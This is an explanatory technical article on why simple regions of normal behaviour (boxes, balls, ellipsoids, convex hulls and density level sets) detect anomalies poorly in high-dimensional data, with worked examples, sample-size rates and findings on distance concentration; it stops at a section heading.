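# Why a simple region of normal behaviour fails to detect anomalies in high-dimensional data

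## What is a normal region, and why start with one?

Anomaly detection is the search for anomalies, which Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, define as observations that deviate considerably from some concept of normality. Banks use it to catch stolen cards, network operators use it to catch intruders, and engineers use it to spot failing spacecraft parts from sensor readings. Statisticians were writing about "discordant observations" in the nineteenth century. Some writers distinguish between anomalies, outliers and novelties. If normal means cats, then a dog is an anomaly, a cat of a rare breed such as the LaPerm is an outlier, and a cat of a newly created breed is a novelty. Ruff and colleagues call all three anomalies because the methods for finding them are essentially the same.

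Any such definition requires someone to decide what is normal first, and the most direct way to do that is geometric. An observation written as a list of numbers is a point in a space with one dimension per number, called the input space. A pump with two sensors gives points in a plane. A 32 by 32 pixel colour image has three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers, so it is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. *Anomaly Detection* (Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar, 2009), a heavily cited survey, describes the simple approach of defining a region that represents normal behaviour and declaring any observation outside it an anomaly. The survey illustrates this with a plane containing two dense clouds of points, which are the normal regions, and a few points far from both.

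Detection starts with the normal data because anomalies are rare, they differ from one another, and usually nobody has labelled them. A factory can record millions of readings from a healthy machine and may have none from the fault that will eventually break it. In *Meta-survey on outlier and anomaly detection*, a survey of surveys, Olteanu, Rossi and Yger (2023) endorse a textbook's summary that virtually all methods build a model of the normal patterns and then score each point by how far it departs from them. Nearly all more elaborate methods therefore build on this recipe, so its weaknesses are worth knowing.

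### The difficulties that were known from the start

Chandola and colleagues immediately give reasons why this recipe is harder than it looks. Most of them apply even to a detector with a single sensor, whose normal region is just an interval between two limits. Normal behaviour changes over time, so last year's limits may be wrong today. Noise can look like a real anomaly. Fraudsters and intruders imitate normal behaviour. The region's border is imprecise, so a point just outside it can be normal. How much deviation matters depends on the field, since a small change in body temperature may mean illness while a similar change in a share price means nothing. Labelled examples for checking the limits are scarce.

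The lack of labels also creates what Olteanu and colleagues describe as a chicken-and-egg problem. Outliers would be easy to find with the true model of normal behaviour, and that model would be easy to fit if the outliers had already been removed. In practice, people fit the model to data that probably contain some anomalies, which stretch the region towards themselves.

Another item on Chandola and colleagues' list is defining a region that encompasses every possible normal behaviour, which they say is very hard. With one sensor, this means choosing a lower and an upper limit, but with thousands of measurements it means finding a closed surface in a space with thousands of dimensions, from examples that cover almost none of that space. Their list does not include the number of dimensions as a difficulty. Olteanu and colleagues found that most of the 25 general surveys they selected do not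 discuss how high dimension affects detection, an omission they call troubling.

According to *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection* (2020), anomalies that are obvious in a few dimensions often become unnoticeable in many. Ruff and colleagues describe how this can happen when measurements that are irrelevant, noisy or spread over a wide range dominate the distance calculation, so that the one abnormal measurement contributes too little to show. In *Anomalous Instance Detection in Deep Learning*, Bulusu, Kailkhura and colleagues (2020) restate the normal-region approach for neural networks and call it naive, partly because the region's boundary is difficult to define in the spaces that such networks create.

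### Box, ball and ellipse

Suppose the pump's two sensors measure temperature and pressure. In normal running, the temperature averages 60°C with a standard deviation of 5, and the pressure averages 4 bar with a standard deviation of 0.5. The two rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9, and their joint distribution is a two-dimensional bell curve. One day the sensors read 67.5°C and 3.25 bar. The temperature is only 1.5 standard deviations above its average, and the pressure is only 1.5 below.

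The simplest region is a box, with a separate range for each sensor. Allowing three standard deviations either side of the average gives 45 to 75°C and 2.5 to 5.5 bar, and the suspicious new point lies well inside both ranges. It also lies inside a ball, which is a circle when there are two sensors. If both readings are measured in standard deviations from their averages, a circle that holds 99% of normal readings has a radius of about 3.6, and the suspicious point is 2.1 from the centre. The harmless point at 67.5°C and 4.75 bar, where the pressure has risen with the temperature as it should, is also 2.1 from the centre, so any circle around that centre includes both points or neither.

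An ellipse can, because it leans along the correlation. Its measure of distance is the Mahalanobis distance, which counts a deviation as large when it runs against the usual relation between the readings. If *u* and *v* are the two readings in standard deviations from their averages, and *r* is their correlation, the squared distance is

D² = (u² − 2ruv + v²) / (1 − r²).

The harmless point has a D² of about 2.4, and the suspicious one has a D² of 45. An ellipse that contains 99% of normal readings has its boundary at D² = 9.2, so it detects the anomaly by a wide margin, while the box and the ball miss it.

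This happens with real measurements too. *Multivariate Control Charts*, a textbook chapter on quality control in manufacturing, gives an example of 20 small batches with two correlated measurements each. Separate charts for the two measurements flag none of the batches. The ellipse flags batches 10 and 20, whose values are normal individually but unusual in combination.

The box also raises too many false alarms. With limits at three standard deviations, a single sensor gives a false alarm with probability 0.0027, or about once in 370 readings. With *p* independent sensors, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − 0.0027)^p, which is 24% for 100 sensors and 93% for 1,000. Bringing the overall rate back to one in 370 with 1,000 sensors would mean widening every range to about 4.7 standard deviations, and a real fault in one sensor would then have to be very large to raise an alarm.

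Extra measurements often expose an anomaly, so measuring less can hide it. Chandola and colleagues give the example of a shopper who usually spends $100 a week but spends $1,000 in the week of Christmas. Spending $1,000 in a week in July would be suspicious, but a limit on the amount alone can't separate it from the Christmas spending, so the date has to become a second dimension. Anyone who wants to catch subtler anomalies therefore has a reason to keep adding dimensions, and detectors end up working in high-dimensional spaces, where a simple normal region works badly.

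Ellipses also fail when normal data form several clusters or lie along a curve. If the pump either idles or runs at full power, one ellipse around both states includes the empty space between them, where a pump stuck halfway would fall. A more flexible region follows the density of the data, meaning the probability per unit of area or volume at each point. It includes every point where the density exceeds some threshold, so it can have any shape and can consist of separate pieces.

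### The formal version

Ruff and colleagues turn this last idea into a definition. They begin with the distribution that truly governs normal observations, which they call the law of normality. Let p(x) be its density at the point x. Density is not itself a probability: a very narrow spike can have an enormous density and hold almost no probability, because it has almost no volume. Choose a threshold τ (the Greek letter tau). The anomalies are all the points with density at or below it,

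A = {x : p(x) ≤ τ},

and the normal region is everything else. Mathematicians call that remaining set, where p(x) > τ, a density level set.

The definition is useful only if the normal region is small compared with the space around it. Ruff and colleagues call this the concentration assumption, which holds if, for some threshold, the level set is non-empty but has a small, bounded volume. Normal data can satisfy it without having hard limits. For example, the bell curve extends infinitely in both directions, but about 95% of its probability lies within 1.96 standard deviations of the average. The assumption doesn't restrict where anomalies can be.

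One can set the threshold indirectly by choosing what share α (alpha) of normal observations may fall outside the region. The region is then the smallest level set that holds at least 1 − α of the normal probability, and α is the false alarm rate. *Mass Volume Curves and Anomaly Ranking* (Clémençon and Thomas, 2017) describes an alternative, the minimum-volume set, which has the least volume of all regions that hold a given share of the probability. If the density is bounded and has no flat parts, this set is the same as the density level set, apart from differences that have zero volume.

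If another region D holds the same probability as a level set C, the parts left after removing their overlap also hold equal probability. The density is above τ throughout C's remainder and at or below τ throughout D's, so D's remainder, and therefore D itself, must have more volume. (The condition about flat parts rules out cases such as a uniform distribution over a square, where any 99% of the square is as small as any other 99%.) For the pump, the level sets are the leaning ellipses. The 99% ellipse has an area of about 12.6 squared standard deviations, compared with 36 for the box and about 40 for the ball.

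The normal region should be small because a detector misses any anomaly that falls inside it. If anomalies were spread uniformly over a bounded space, the share missed would be proportional to the region's volume, and the minimum-volume set would miss the fewest anomalies of any region with the same false-alarm rate. Ruff and colleagues point out that several standard methods implicitly assume this uniform spread. The assumption is a convenient guess about unseen data, and it fails when, for example, a fraudster imitates ordinary customers.

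In almost every application p(x) is also unknown, so people have to estimate the region from a sample. One way is to estimate the whole density and then cut it at a threshold. A kernel density estimate, for instance, places a small bump on each training point and adds up the bumps. Another way is to estimate the boundary directly. Support vector data description does this by finding the smallest ball around the data, while allowing a few points to stay outside with a penalty. The argument for estimating the boundary directly is that the detector needs only one level set, whereas a full density contains all of them, and that the amount of data needed to estimate a density grows very fast with the number of dimensions.

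### How to tell whether a region is any good

A detector can make two kinds of mistake. It can flag a normal point, which is a false alarm, or let an anomaly through, which is a miss. Either kind is easy to avoid if the other doesn't matter. For example, a ball large enough to contain all the data never gives a false alarm on them. Shrinking the region reduces misses but adds false alarms, and the right balance depends on how much harm each mistake does. A hospital may accept many false alarms to avoid missing a disease, while someone monitoring a constant stream of machine data may not.

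Most detectors therefore output a score, such as the negative logarithm of the estimated density, and leave the threshold for later. The usual summary of a score is the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It equals the chance that a randomly chosen anomaly gets a more anomalous score than a randomly chosen normal point, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A second measure, FPR95, fixes the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of normal data, and reports the share of anomalies that it accepts along with them. Lower is better. (The letters stand for "false positive rate", and the positives here are the points accepted as normal, the reverse of everyday talk about alarms.)

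*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues, 2026) reports both measures for a detector built for networks that classify photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. With one of these networks, and handwritten digits as the anomalies, the AUROC was 0.986 and the FPR95 was 3.5%. On SSB-Hard, a difficult set of images from other classes, the AUROC was 0.726, but the FPR95 was 83.8%. This means that at the threshold that flags 5% of normal images, the detector caught fewer than one anomaly in six. If one input in a thousand were an anomaly of this kind, the detector would raise roughly 300 false alarms for each anomaly it caught.

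Research on neural networks calls normal data in-distribution and anomalous data out-of-distribution (OOD). In-distribution data come from the same distribution as the training data, and OOD data come from a different one. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, distinguish two ways the distribution can change. Semantic shift introduces new kinds of content, such as an animal that belongs to none of the classes the network was trained on. Covariate shift changes the conditions but not the correct label, as when fog or a different camera changes how a runway looks in a photograph.

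Whether to count covariate shift as an anomaly is a choice, and researchers choose differently. Karmacharya and colleagues try to detect it. *COOkeD* (2025) treats such input as in-distribution, arguing that a classifier ought to cope with it. Yang and colleagues report that most work on OOD detection is about semantic shift, but they accept that a medical system might reasonably refuse anything unlike its training data. A detector that flags every foggy runway can therefore be rated good or bad on the same images, depending on which standard is used.

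One can also choose the space in which to draw the region. Ruff and colleagues note that a white cat can be closer to a dog, pixel by pixel, than to other cats. A region in input space that includes all the cats may then include the dog. A neural network turns its input into a list of numbers at each layer, and each list is a point in that layer's feature space. If training has gone well, images with similar content lie close together there. One can draw the same shapes in feature space as in input space. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) test one monitor that draws boxes around the features of the training data and another that uses the Mahalanobis distance, which extends the pump's ellipse to many more dimensions.

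### What the region has to do

Whatever space it is drawn in, a normal region is useful as a warning only if a realistic amount of data is enough to locate its boundary, including the parts that correspond to rare but harmless behaviour. Anomalies must also fall outside the region, which the definition guarantees only for points that are improbable under the true distribution of normal behaviour. The pump's faulty reading was outside the ellipse but inside the box, and with thousands of sensors nobody can check on a plot which kind of region they have drawn.

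The last requirement is that falling outside the region should go with failure of the system being monitored. Bulusu and colleagues describe the purpose of anomaly detection in deep learning as detecting inputs so different from the training data that nobody should trust the network's output. This assumes that unfamiliar inputs are the ones a network gets wrong. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026), which studies runway detection for landing aircraft, uses separate monitors for unfamiliar inputs and for misbehaviour of the network, because a network can be right about a strange image and wrong about an ordinary one.

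## How much data does it take to find the boundary?

A few hundred readings are enough to estimate the upper and lower limits of a single sensor's normal range fairly well. As sensors are added, the space containing the boundary grows much faster than the number of readings anyone could realistically collect.

The growth is easiest to calculate for data that fill a cube evenly. If the cube has edges of length 1, a smaller cube inside it that holds 10% of the data needs a volume of 0.1, so in d dimensions its edge length is 0.1^(1/d). That is 0.1 at d = 1, 0.79 at d = 10, 0.98 at d = 100 and 0.999 at d = 3,072, the number of values in a 32 by 32 colour image. We can't learn what is normal near one particular point from a cube that spans almost the whole range of every measurement, but a noticeably smaller cube would contain hardly any data.

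Counting combinations leads to the same conclusion. Suppose each sensor can only read "high" or "low". Twenty sensors have about a million possible combinations, so a million readings of all twenty would average one per combination. A hundred sensors have about 10^30, and nearly all of them will never appear in the data. Some of the missing combinations are faults and others are harmless states that the machine hasn't happened to enter, but the training data doesn't show which are which.

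Shapes that look alike on a plot can also differ greatly in volume when there are many dimensions. A circle that touches all four sides of a square fills 79% of it, and the equivalent ball inside a cube fills 52%. In 10 dimensions the ball fills about 0.25%. Vowels (2022) calculates in *Typical Yet Unlikely and Normally Abnormal* that by 20 dimensions the cube is more than 40 million times larger than the ball. A point is in the ball only if its squared deviations from the centre add up to no more than the squared radius, and with many dimensions even moderate deviations exceed that total. The rest of the cube's volume is in its corners, where many measurements are some way from the centre at once.

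### A box around many sensors

The corners matter because a box includes them. If a box spans the central 99% of normal readings on each of d independent sensors, it contains 0.99^d of all normal points. That is 37% for 100 sensors and about one in 26 trillion for 3,072.

Widening the ranges reduces false alarms again, but it also enlarges the box. For the whole box to hold 95% of normal points with 100 sensors, each range has to contain 99.95% of its sensor's readings. If the readings follow bell curves, the limits move from 2.58 to 3.47 standard deviations either side of the average. Each range becomes only 35% wider, but the volume of the box grows by a factor of 1.35^100, or about ten trillion. With 3,072 sensors, the limits move to about 4.3 standard deviations, and the volume grows by a factor of about 10^685. If anomalies were spread evenly over a space large enough to contain both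 boxes, the number of missed anomalies would grow by the same factor.

The widened box is much larger than it needs to be. For 100 independent bell curves with equal spread, a ball with a radius of 11.2 standard deviations also holds 95% of the data, but the box has about 10^19 times the ball's volume. Even the original box, which holds only 37% of the data, has about a million times the ball's volume. If a fault moves all 100 sensors two standard deviations from their averages, each reading is still within its own limits, so the readings fall inside both boxes. Together they are 20 standard deviations from the centre, far outside the ball.

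Real measurements are usually correlated, which slows the loss of normal points. An early example is Daniels (1952), *The "Average Man"?*, which used the US Air Force's 1950 measurements of 4,063 flying personnel. Daniels chose ten of the measurements that matter for clothing and counted a man as roughly average on one of them if he was within about 0.3 standard deviations of the mean. For most measurements, this range included the middle 25 to 30% of the men. 1,055 men were of average height, and 302 of those also had an average chest. Only 73 of them were also average in sleeve length and crotch height, and no one was average on all ten measurements.

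If the measurements were independent, multiplying their separate shares would give 22 men after four steps, but Daniels found 73. After all ten steps, it would give about 0.01. Correlation therefore kept more men inside the box, but not enough for the box to work. A detector's ranges are far wider than these. With 99% ranges, ten measurements exclude at most 10% of normal points, however the measurements are related, and the problem starts when there are hundreds of measurements.

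### A region that can take any shape

A box fits poorly even when readings are independent, and normal data can form clusters, curves or rings. A density level set can take any of these shapes. *Optimal rates for plug-in estimators of density level sets* (Rigollet and Vert, 2009) studies how much data this flexibility requires when we first estimate the density and then cut it at the threshold τ.

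Their main example is the kernel density estimate, with bumps of some width h. Wide bumps blur the density. The resulting error is of order h^b, where b measures how smooth the true density is: close to any point near the threshold, a polynomial has to match the density with an error no larger than a constant times the distance to the power b. Narrow bumps cause a different error, because only about nh^d of the n training points fall under each one, and the estimate then fluctuates by about 1/√(nh^d). Making the two errors equal gives the best width, n^(−1/(2b+d)), and a typical error in the density at a single point of

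n^(−b/(2b+d)).

The dimension d is in the denominator of the exponent, so extra data help more slowly as d grows. Halving the error means multiplying the data by 2^((2b+d)/b). If b = 2, which roughly means that the curvature of the density is bounded, this factor is about 6 in one dimension, 128 in 10, and 2^52, or 4.5 quadrillion, in 100. Greater smoothness lowers it a lot, to 4,096 in 100 dimensions when b = 10. But someone would need a reason to believe that the density is that smooth, which is hard to check when the data are sparse in 100 dimensions.

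A small error in the density can still cause a large error in the boundary where the density is nearly flat, just as a centimetre's rise in a lake can move the shoreline a long way across a mudflat. Rigollet and Vert therefore need a second assumption, a margin condition, which limits how flat the density can be near the threshold τ. The volume of the region where the density is within ε of τ, but not equal to it, must be at most a constant times ε^γ. The standard case is γ = 1, where the density crosses the threshold with a nonzero slope.

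Under these two assumptions, the volume that the kernel method assigns to the wrong side of the boundary shrinks at least as fast as

(n / log n)^(−γb/(2b+d)),

where γ is at most 1 for densities with b of 1 or more. If mistakes count in proportion to how far the true density is from the threshold, the rate improves to n^(−(1+γ)b/(2b+d)), because many of the mistakes are close calls. The dimension remains in the denominator either way.

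Rigollet and Vert show that the density estimate has to be accurate only near the threshold. Elsewhere it is enough to know whether the density is above or below it. This supports the argument that a detector needs only one level set and can skip the rest of the density, but the amount of data needed still depends on the dimension. They also prove a matching lower bound. When γb is at most 1, no method that works from the sample can beat these rates for every density that meets the assumptions, even if it draws the boundary directly instead of estimating the density first. With b = γ = 1, and ignoring the logarithmic factor, halving the misplaced volume takes 8 times the data in one dimension, 4,096 times in 10 and about 5 × 10^30 times in 100.

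The proof starts with a density that equals the threshold everywhere in a cube and divides the cube into a fine grid. In selected pairs of cells, it raises the density slightly in one cell and lowers it in the other. The raised cells form the normal region. The only way to find them is to compare the numbers of sample points in the two cells of each pair. The number of cells grows exponentially with the dimension, so each cell receives too few points for a reliable comparison.

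This is a worst case, and a particular density may be much easier, especially if the data vary in only a few directions. The lower bound doesn't cover b = 2 with γ = 1, so for that combination the theorem guarantees what the kernel method can achieve but doesn't rule out a better result.

Mildly restricting the region's shape does not remove the dependence on dimension either. *Minimax Hausdorff estimation of density level sets* (Rodríguez-Casal and Saavedra-Nieves, 2019) assumes that a ball of some fixed radius can roll around the outside of the region and touch every point of its boundary. This rules out sharp notches but allows holes and bends. Error here is the greatest distance from any point of either the true or the estimated region to the other region. If the density has p continuous derivatives, the error shrinks at the slower of the rates (log n / n)^(p/(d+2p)) and (log n / n)^(2/(d+1)).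 With p = 2 and d = 100, the first is slower. Apart from the logarithm, it is the same rate as before, so halving the error still takes 2^52 times as much data.

### New images fall outside the old ones

The convex hull of the training data is a region that can be defined without estimating density. It is the smallest region that contains every training point and the straight line between any two points in the region. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the training points. Many researchers call a prediction inside the hull interpolation and one outside it extrapolation, and they expect a model to do worse outside. That would make the hull a natural choice of normal region.

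*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) argues that with more than about 100 dimensions, a new sample almost never falls inside the convex hull of the training data. The paper quotes a theorem about points spread evenly over a d-dimensional ball, which gives a critical sample size of 2^(d/2)/d. As d grows, the chance that a new point lands in the hull tends to 0 with fewer training points than this, and supposedly tends to 1 with more.

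The first half of the theorem holds, but the second half is wrong. At a sample size of roughly 2^(d/2), a point first lands inside the hull of the others, but it takes far more points before nearly every new point lands there. *A note on volume thresholds for random polytopes* (Chakraborti, Tkocz and Vritsiou, 2020) shows that the hull fills the ball only when the sample reaches about d^(d/2) points. For 100 dimensions, the quoted theorem gives about 10^13 points, while the correct threshold is about 10^100. A cube is easier to fill, with a threshold of about 2.14^d, or 10^33 points for 100 dimensions. The correction strengthens the argument against the hull. The paper also proves that the required sample grows at least exponentially for a broad class of symmetric, single-peaked distributions, so the problem is not limited to the ball and the cube.

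Balestriero and colleagues also tested real images: handwritten digits from MNIST, small colour photographs from CIFAR and larger ones from ImageNet. They reduced each image, either by cutting out its centre or by blurring and shrinking it, and measured what share of the test images fell inside the hull of the training images. This share dropped exponentially as they kept more pixels and became negligible well before the images reached full size. The largest versions they tried had 147 numbers each, less than 1% of those in a full ImageNet picture.

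The internal features of a trained network gave a similar result. The network turned each image into 512 features, and the test used random subsets of them. With 10 features, at least 90% of test images from each collection were inside the hull. With 20, the share was 52% for MNIST, 26% for ImageNet and 21% for CIFAR. With 30, it was 14% for MNIST and at most 1% for the other two.

Even when data follow a thin curve, the number of training points needed for their convex hull to contain new points depends on how many dimensions the curve bends through. If the training points are the two ends of an arc, their hull is the straight line segment joining them, so a new point halfway along the arc is outside it. In a synthetic test with a one-dimensional curve that wound through more and more dimensions, the training set had to grow exponentially to keep the same share of new points inside the hull.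 When the data stayed in a flat four-dimensional slice of a larger space, adding dimensions to the larger space didn't change how much training data was needed.

Used as a normal region, the hull has a false alarm rate close to 100% on ordinary images. The implications for generalisation, a model's accuracy on inputs it wasn't trained on, are less clear. Image classifiers do well on test images outside the hull, so being outside isn't by itself a sign of failure. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that hull membership is a poor guide to generalisation and call for better geometric definitions. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already observed that generalising in high dimensions requires handling points outside the hull, even when new data come from the training distribution, because volume is concentrated near the boundary.

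None of this shows that networks work well far from their training data, because the test doesn't measure how far outside the hull a point is. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, trained small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and compressed the 128 features in their last hidden layer. Eight numbers, and sometimes four, were enough to keep the original accuracy, and nearly all test images were inside the hull in those compressed spaces.

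With 16 numbers, only about half the images were inside the hull, so those inside could be compared with those outside. Being inside the hull was a weak predictor of whether the network would classify an image correctly. Distance to the nearest training image was a better predictor, both inside the hull and outside, except in one set of poorly performing CIFAR-10 networks, where some of the distance measures didn't show this pattern. The hull experiments therefore rule out one particular boundary but leave open whether a region based on closeness to the training data would work. That depends on whether distances are still informative in so many dimensions.

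### Choosing a simple shape in advance

The data requirement is exponential because the region can take almost any shape. Finding a region takes far less data if its shape is fixed beforehand as a ball or an ellipsoid (an ellipse in any number of dimensions). In *Computing High-dimensional Confidence Sets for Arbitrary Distributions*, Gao, Shan and colleagues (2025) call finding the smallest region that contains a given share of the probability statistically intractable in general. They therefore look for a region nearly as small as the best one in a chosen family of shapes.

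The relevant measure of the family's simplicity is its Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of points that members of the family can divide into inside and outside in every possible way. For intervals on a line it is 2, because no interval can include the outer two of three points and exclude the middle one. For balls it is d + 1, and for ellipsoids it is d(d + 1)/2 + d.

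If a family of regions has VC dimension V, the share of n samples inside a region differs from the true share by at most about √(V/n), for all regions in the family at once. Halving this error takes four times the data in any number of dimensions, but reaching a given error takes more data in higher dimensions. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.1 in 3,072 dimensions takes about 300,000 images for a ball and 470 million for an ellipsoid, while CIFAR has 50,000 training images. These guarantees hold for any distribution, and easier distributions may need fewer images, but people can collect datasets of even these sizes.

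Computing time is a separate obstacle. Finding the smallest ball that contains 95% of an arbitrary set of points is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. *Learning Confidence Ellipsoids and Applications to Robust Subspace Recovery* (Gao, Shan and colleagues, 2025) gives a fast algorithm for ellipsoids, with a guarantee that depends on how elongated the best ellipsoid is. Suppose that the best ellipsoid's longest axis is 10 times its shortest in 100 dimensions, and that the user tolerates roughly ten times as many normal points outside, up to a constant. The guarantee then allows an ellipsoid about 2.1 times as wide as the best one in each direction on average, which makes its volume about 10^32 times larger.

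The main drawback of a simple family is that it may contain no good region. Clémençon and Thomas note that methods of this type assume the family is rich enough to include the density level sets, or at least reasonable approximations to them. If it isn't, more data will only help identify the best region in the family more precisely, and that region will still be a bad one.

If the pump's idling and full-power readings each fill a ball of radius 1, with the centres 10 apart, the smallest single ball around both has a radius of 6. With two sensors, its area is 18 times that of the two circles together. With 100 sensors, its volume is about 3 × 10^77 times the combined volume of the two smaller balls. An ellipsoid includes less empty space because it can be long in one direction and narrow in the others. But every convex region around both clusters includes the point halfway between them, however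 many readings are used to fit it.

Two separate balls would solve this. The first of the two papers by Gao and colleagues covers such unions, and the number of samples in its guarantee grows in proportion to the number of balls. But someone has to choose how many balls to use. With too few, the region covers empty space, and if the number keeps rising to follow every detail of the data, the family becomes flexible enough that the exponential rates apply again.

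Normal data alone won't reveal a bad choice of shape for the region. A region of any shape can be scaled until it holds 95% of a fresh set of normal readings, and a technique called conformal prediction uses this scaling to guarantee a false alarm rate in any number of dimensions, as long as future normal readings resemble past ones. The single ball around both pump states passes this check as easily as the two small balls do. The difference appears only when a pump gets stuck halfway between the two states, because the single ball counts those readings as normal.

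## Do distances still tell normal points from anomalies?

A detector can flag any point that lies too far from the centre of the normal data or from the nearest training points. Either rule works only if anomalies are measurably farther away than normal points. This seems doubtful in high dimensions because distances between points can become very similar, an effect called distance concentration.

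### Nearest and farthest neighbours

The best-known theorem on distance concentration comes from database research, where people search for the stored item nearest to a query. In 1999, Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues, in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, considered a fixed number of data points from one distribution and a query point chosen independently of them. Let D be the distance from the query to a random data point in d dimensions, and let E stand for the average. The theorem assumes that, for some positive constant p,

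Var(D^p) / (E[D^p])² → 0 as d grows.

In other words, the spread of the distances becomes small compared with their average size. The conclusion is that for any ε above 0, however small, the probability that

D_max ≤ (1 + ε) D_min

tends to 1, where D_max and D_min are the distances to the farthest and the nearest data point.

The proof starts by dividing D^p by its average. The result has an average of 1 and a variance that tends to 0, so it is almost certainly close to 1. Because the number of data points is fixed, this is true of all of them at once, including the nearest and the farthest, so the ratio of their distances also tends to 1. The proof relies only on the shrinking relative spread, not on the geometry of high-dimensional space.

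Independent measurements with the same distribution meet the condition. For two random points in a d-dimensional cube, the squared distance is a sum of d independent terms, so its average grows in proportion to d and its standard deviation only in proportion to √d. The standard deviation is 12% of the average at d = 100 and 2% at d = 3,072. Independence isn't necessary, since Beyer and colleagues give an example that meets the condition even though every measurement is correlated with every other.

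The theorem doesn't say how fast the distances converge, so Beyer and colleagues simulated it with a million data points and 1,000 queries. With uniform data in one dimension, the farthest point was about 10 million times as far away as the nearest. The ratio fell to around 10 in 10 dimensions and 4 in 20 dimensions. Correlated data gave almost the same results. They conclude that the distinction between near and far can blur with as few as 10 to 15 dimensions. The one-dimensional ratio exaggerates the fall, because with a million points on a line, a query's nearest neighbour is extremely close. A ratio of 4 would still be more than enough for many detectors.

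They also found that distances keep their contrast if the query nearly coincides with a stored point, if the data really vary in only a few dimensions, or if the data form well-separated clusters and the query falls inside one. In their simulation, points on a flat plane kept the contrast of two-dimensional data even when the plane lay in 100-dimensional space. The cluster exception helps less with anomaly detection, because an anomaly may fall outside every cluster, and the theorem can then apply to the choice of the nearest cluster.

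However, the theorem compares the distances from one query to many data points, while a detector has to compare one query with another. If an anomaly is 20% farther from every training point than normal points are, it will still be easy to detect, even if its nearest and farthest training points are almost equally far away.

### How far from the centre is an anomaly?

The comparison that a detector needs is easy to calculate for d independent readings that each follow a bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1, known together as a standard Gaussian. The squared distance from the centre is

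R² = x₁² + x₂² + … + x_d².

Each square x² has an average of 1 and a variance of 3 − 1² = 2, because the average of x⁴ is 3. Variances of independent terms add, so R², the sum of the d squares, has an average of d and a standard deviation of √(2d). R is therefore close to √d, with a standard deviation of about √(2d) / (2√d) = 0.71, whatever the number of dimensions.

Nearly all samples therefore lie in a thin shell with a radius of about √d, and the centre is almost empty even though the density is highest there. In 100 dimensions the shell's radius is 10. According to Vowels, just over 84% of samples are then between 9 and 11 from the centre, and about 0.2% are closer than 8. In 3,072 dimensions the radius is about 55, and the shell is no thicker.

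Suppose a fault adds 6 standard deviations to only one reading. This adds 36 to R² on average. A different fault adds 1 standard deviation to every reading, which adds d on average. The table shows how these additions compare with the normal variation in R², and how often a ball and a box that each contain 95% of normal points detect each fault.

| | d = 10 | d = 1,000 | d = 3,072 |
|---|---|---|---|
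| Standard deviation of R² for normal readings | 4.5 | 45 | 78 |
| **One reading shifted by 6:** addition to R², in those standard deviations | 8.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Flagged by the ball | over 99% | 20% | 12% |
| Flagged by the box | over 99% | 98% | 96% |
| **Every reading shifted by 1:** addition to R², in those standard deviations | 2.2 | 22 | 39 |
| Flagged by the ball | 54% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
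| Flagged by the box | 31% | 68% | 77% |

As dimensions are added, the ball stops detecting a large fault in one reading but easily detects a small fault in every reading. Despite the volume wasted in its corners, the box is much better at catching the single bad reading, because it sets a separate limit for each reading.

In general, the ball can detect a fault if the squared shifts of all the readings add up to clearly more than √(2d). With 3,072 readings, a single reading would have to shift by about 11.4 standard deviations for the ball to catch the fault half the time. The ball would catch it equally often if 130 readings each shifted by 1 standard deviation. Adding dimensions therefore makes a fault easier to detect if it shifts a fixed share of the readings, but harder if it shifts only a fixed number.

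Because the shell is thin, the ball is also very sensitive to harmless changes shared by all sensors. Suppose that ageing sensors become slightly noisier, so that the variance of every reading rises by 5%. With 10 sensors, the ball's false alarm rate rises from 5% to 6.5%. With 3,072 sensors, it rises from 5% to about 61%, because the whole shell moves outwards by two of its own standard deviations. The threshold would therefore need frequent adjustment, and the ball would still barely detect a large fault in one sensor.

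### Irrelevant measurements

Zimek, Schubert and Kriegel (2012), in *Outlier Detection in High-Dimensional Data*, argue that concentration in itself is not the main problem. They simulated 100,000 normal points in up to 1,000 dimensions and added one outlier. They scored points with the local outlier factor (LOF), which compares the density of the data around a point with the density around its neighbours. It is about 1 for an ordinary point and higher for an isolated one. When the outlier was two standard deviations from the average in every dimension, it stood out more clearly as dimensions were added, even though the distances between normal points were concentrating.

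They then fixed the number of dimensions at 100 and varied how many were relevant, meaning dimensions in which the outlier deviated. In the irrelevant dimensions, its values followed the same random distribution as the normal points' values. Enough irrelevant dimensions can hide an outlier. In this Gaussian simulation, the average squared distance between two normal points is 200. Between the outlier and a normal point, it is 200 + 3k, where k is the number of relevant dimensions. The outlier is therefore about 58% farther away than a normal point would be when all 100 dimensions are relevant, but only 7% farther away when 10 are. The calculation is the same whether the irrelevant dimensions are sensors, pixels or features inside a neural network.

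Houle, Kriegel and colleagues found the same pattern in *Can Shared-Neighbor Distances Defeat the Curse of Dimensionality?* (2010). They generated 10,000 points in 100 clusters, with up to 640 dimensions, and tested whether distance ranked members of a point's own cluster ahead of other points. The contrast between near and far distances shrank in all their main datasets as the number of dimensions grew. When every dimension helped to distinguish the clusters, they were still easy to separate in 640 dimensions. When only 10 dimensions helped, the average AUROC stayed below 0.6, whether they used ordinary distance or counted how many near neighbours two points share. Counting shared neighbours gave better rankings than ordinary distance when the clusters were at all distinguishable.

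Rankings can therefore remain good even when the distances are nearly equal. Zimek and colleagues warn that choosing a threshold may then be virtually impossible, because outliers and normal points have almost identical scores. Setting the region's size with fresh normal data, as conformal prediction does, still gives a usable threshold, but a small change can move the normal scores away from it, as in the example of the ageing sensors.

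### Data with a few underlying causes

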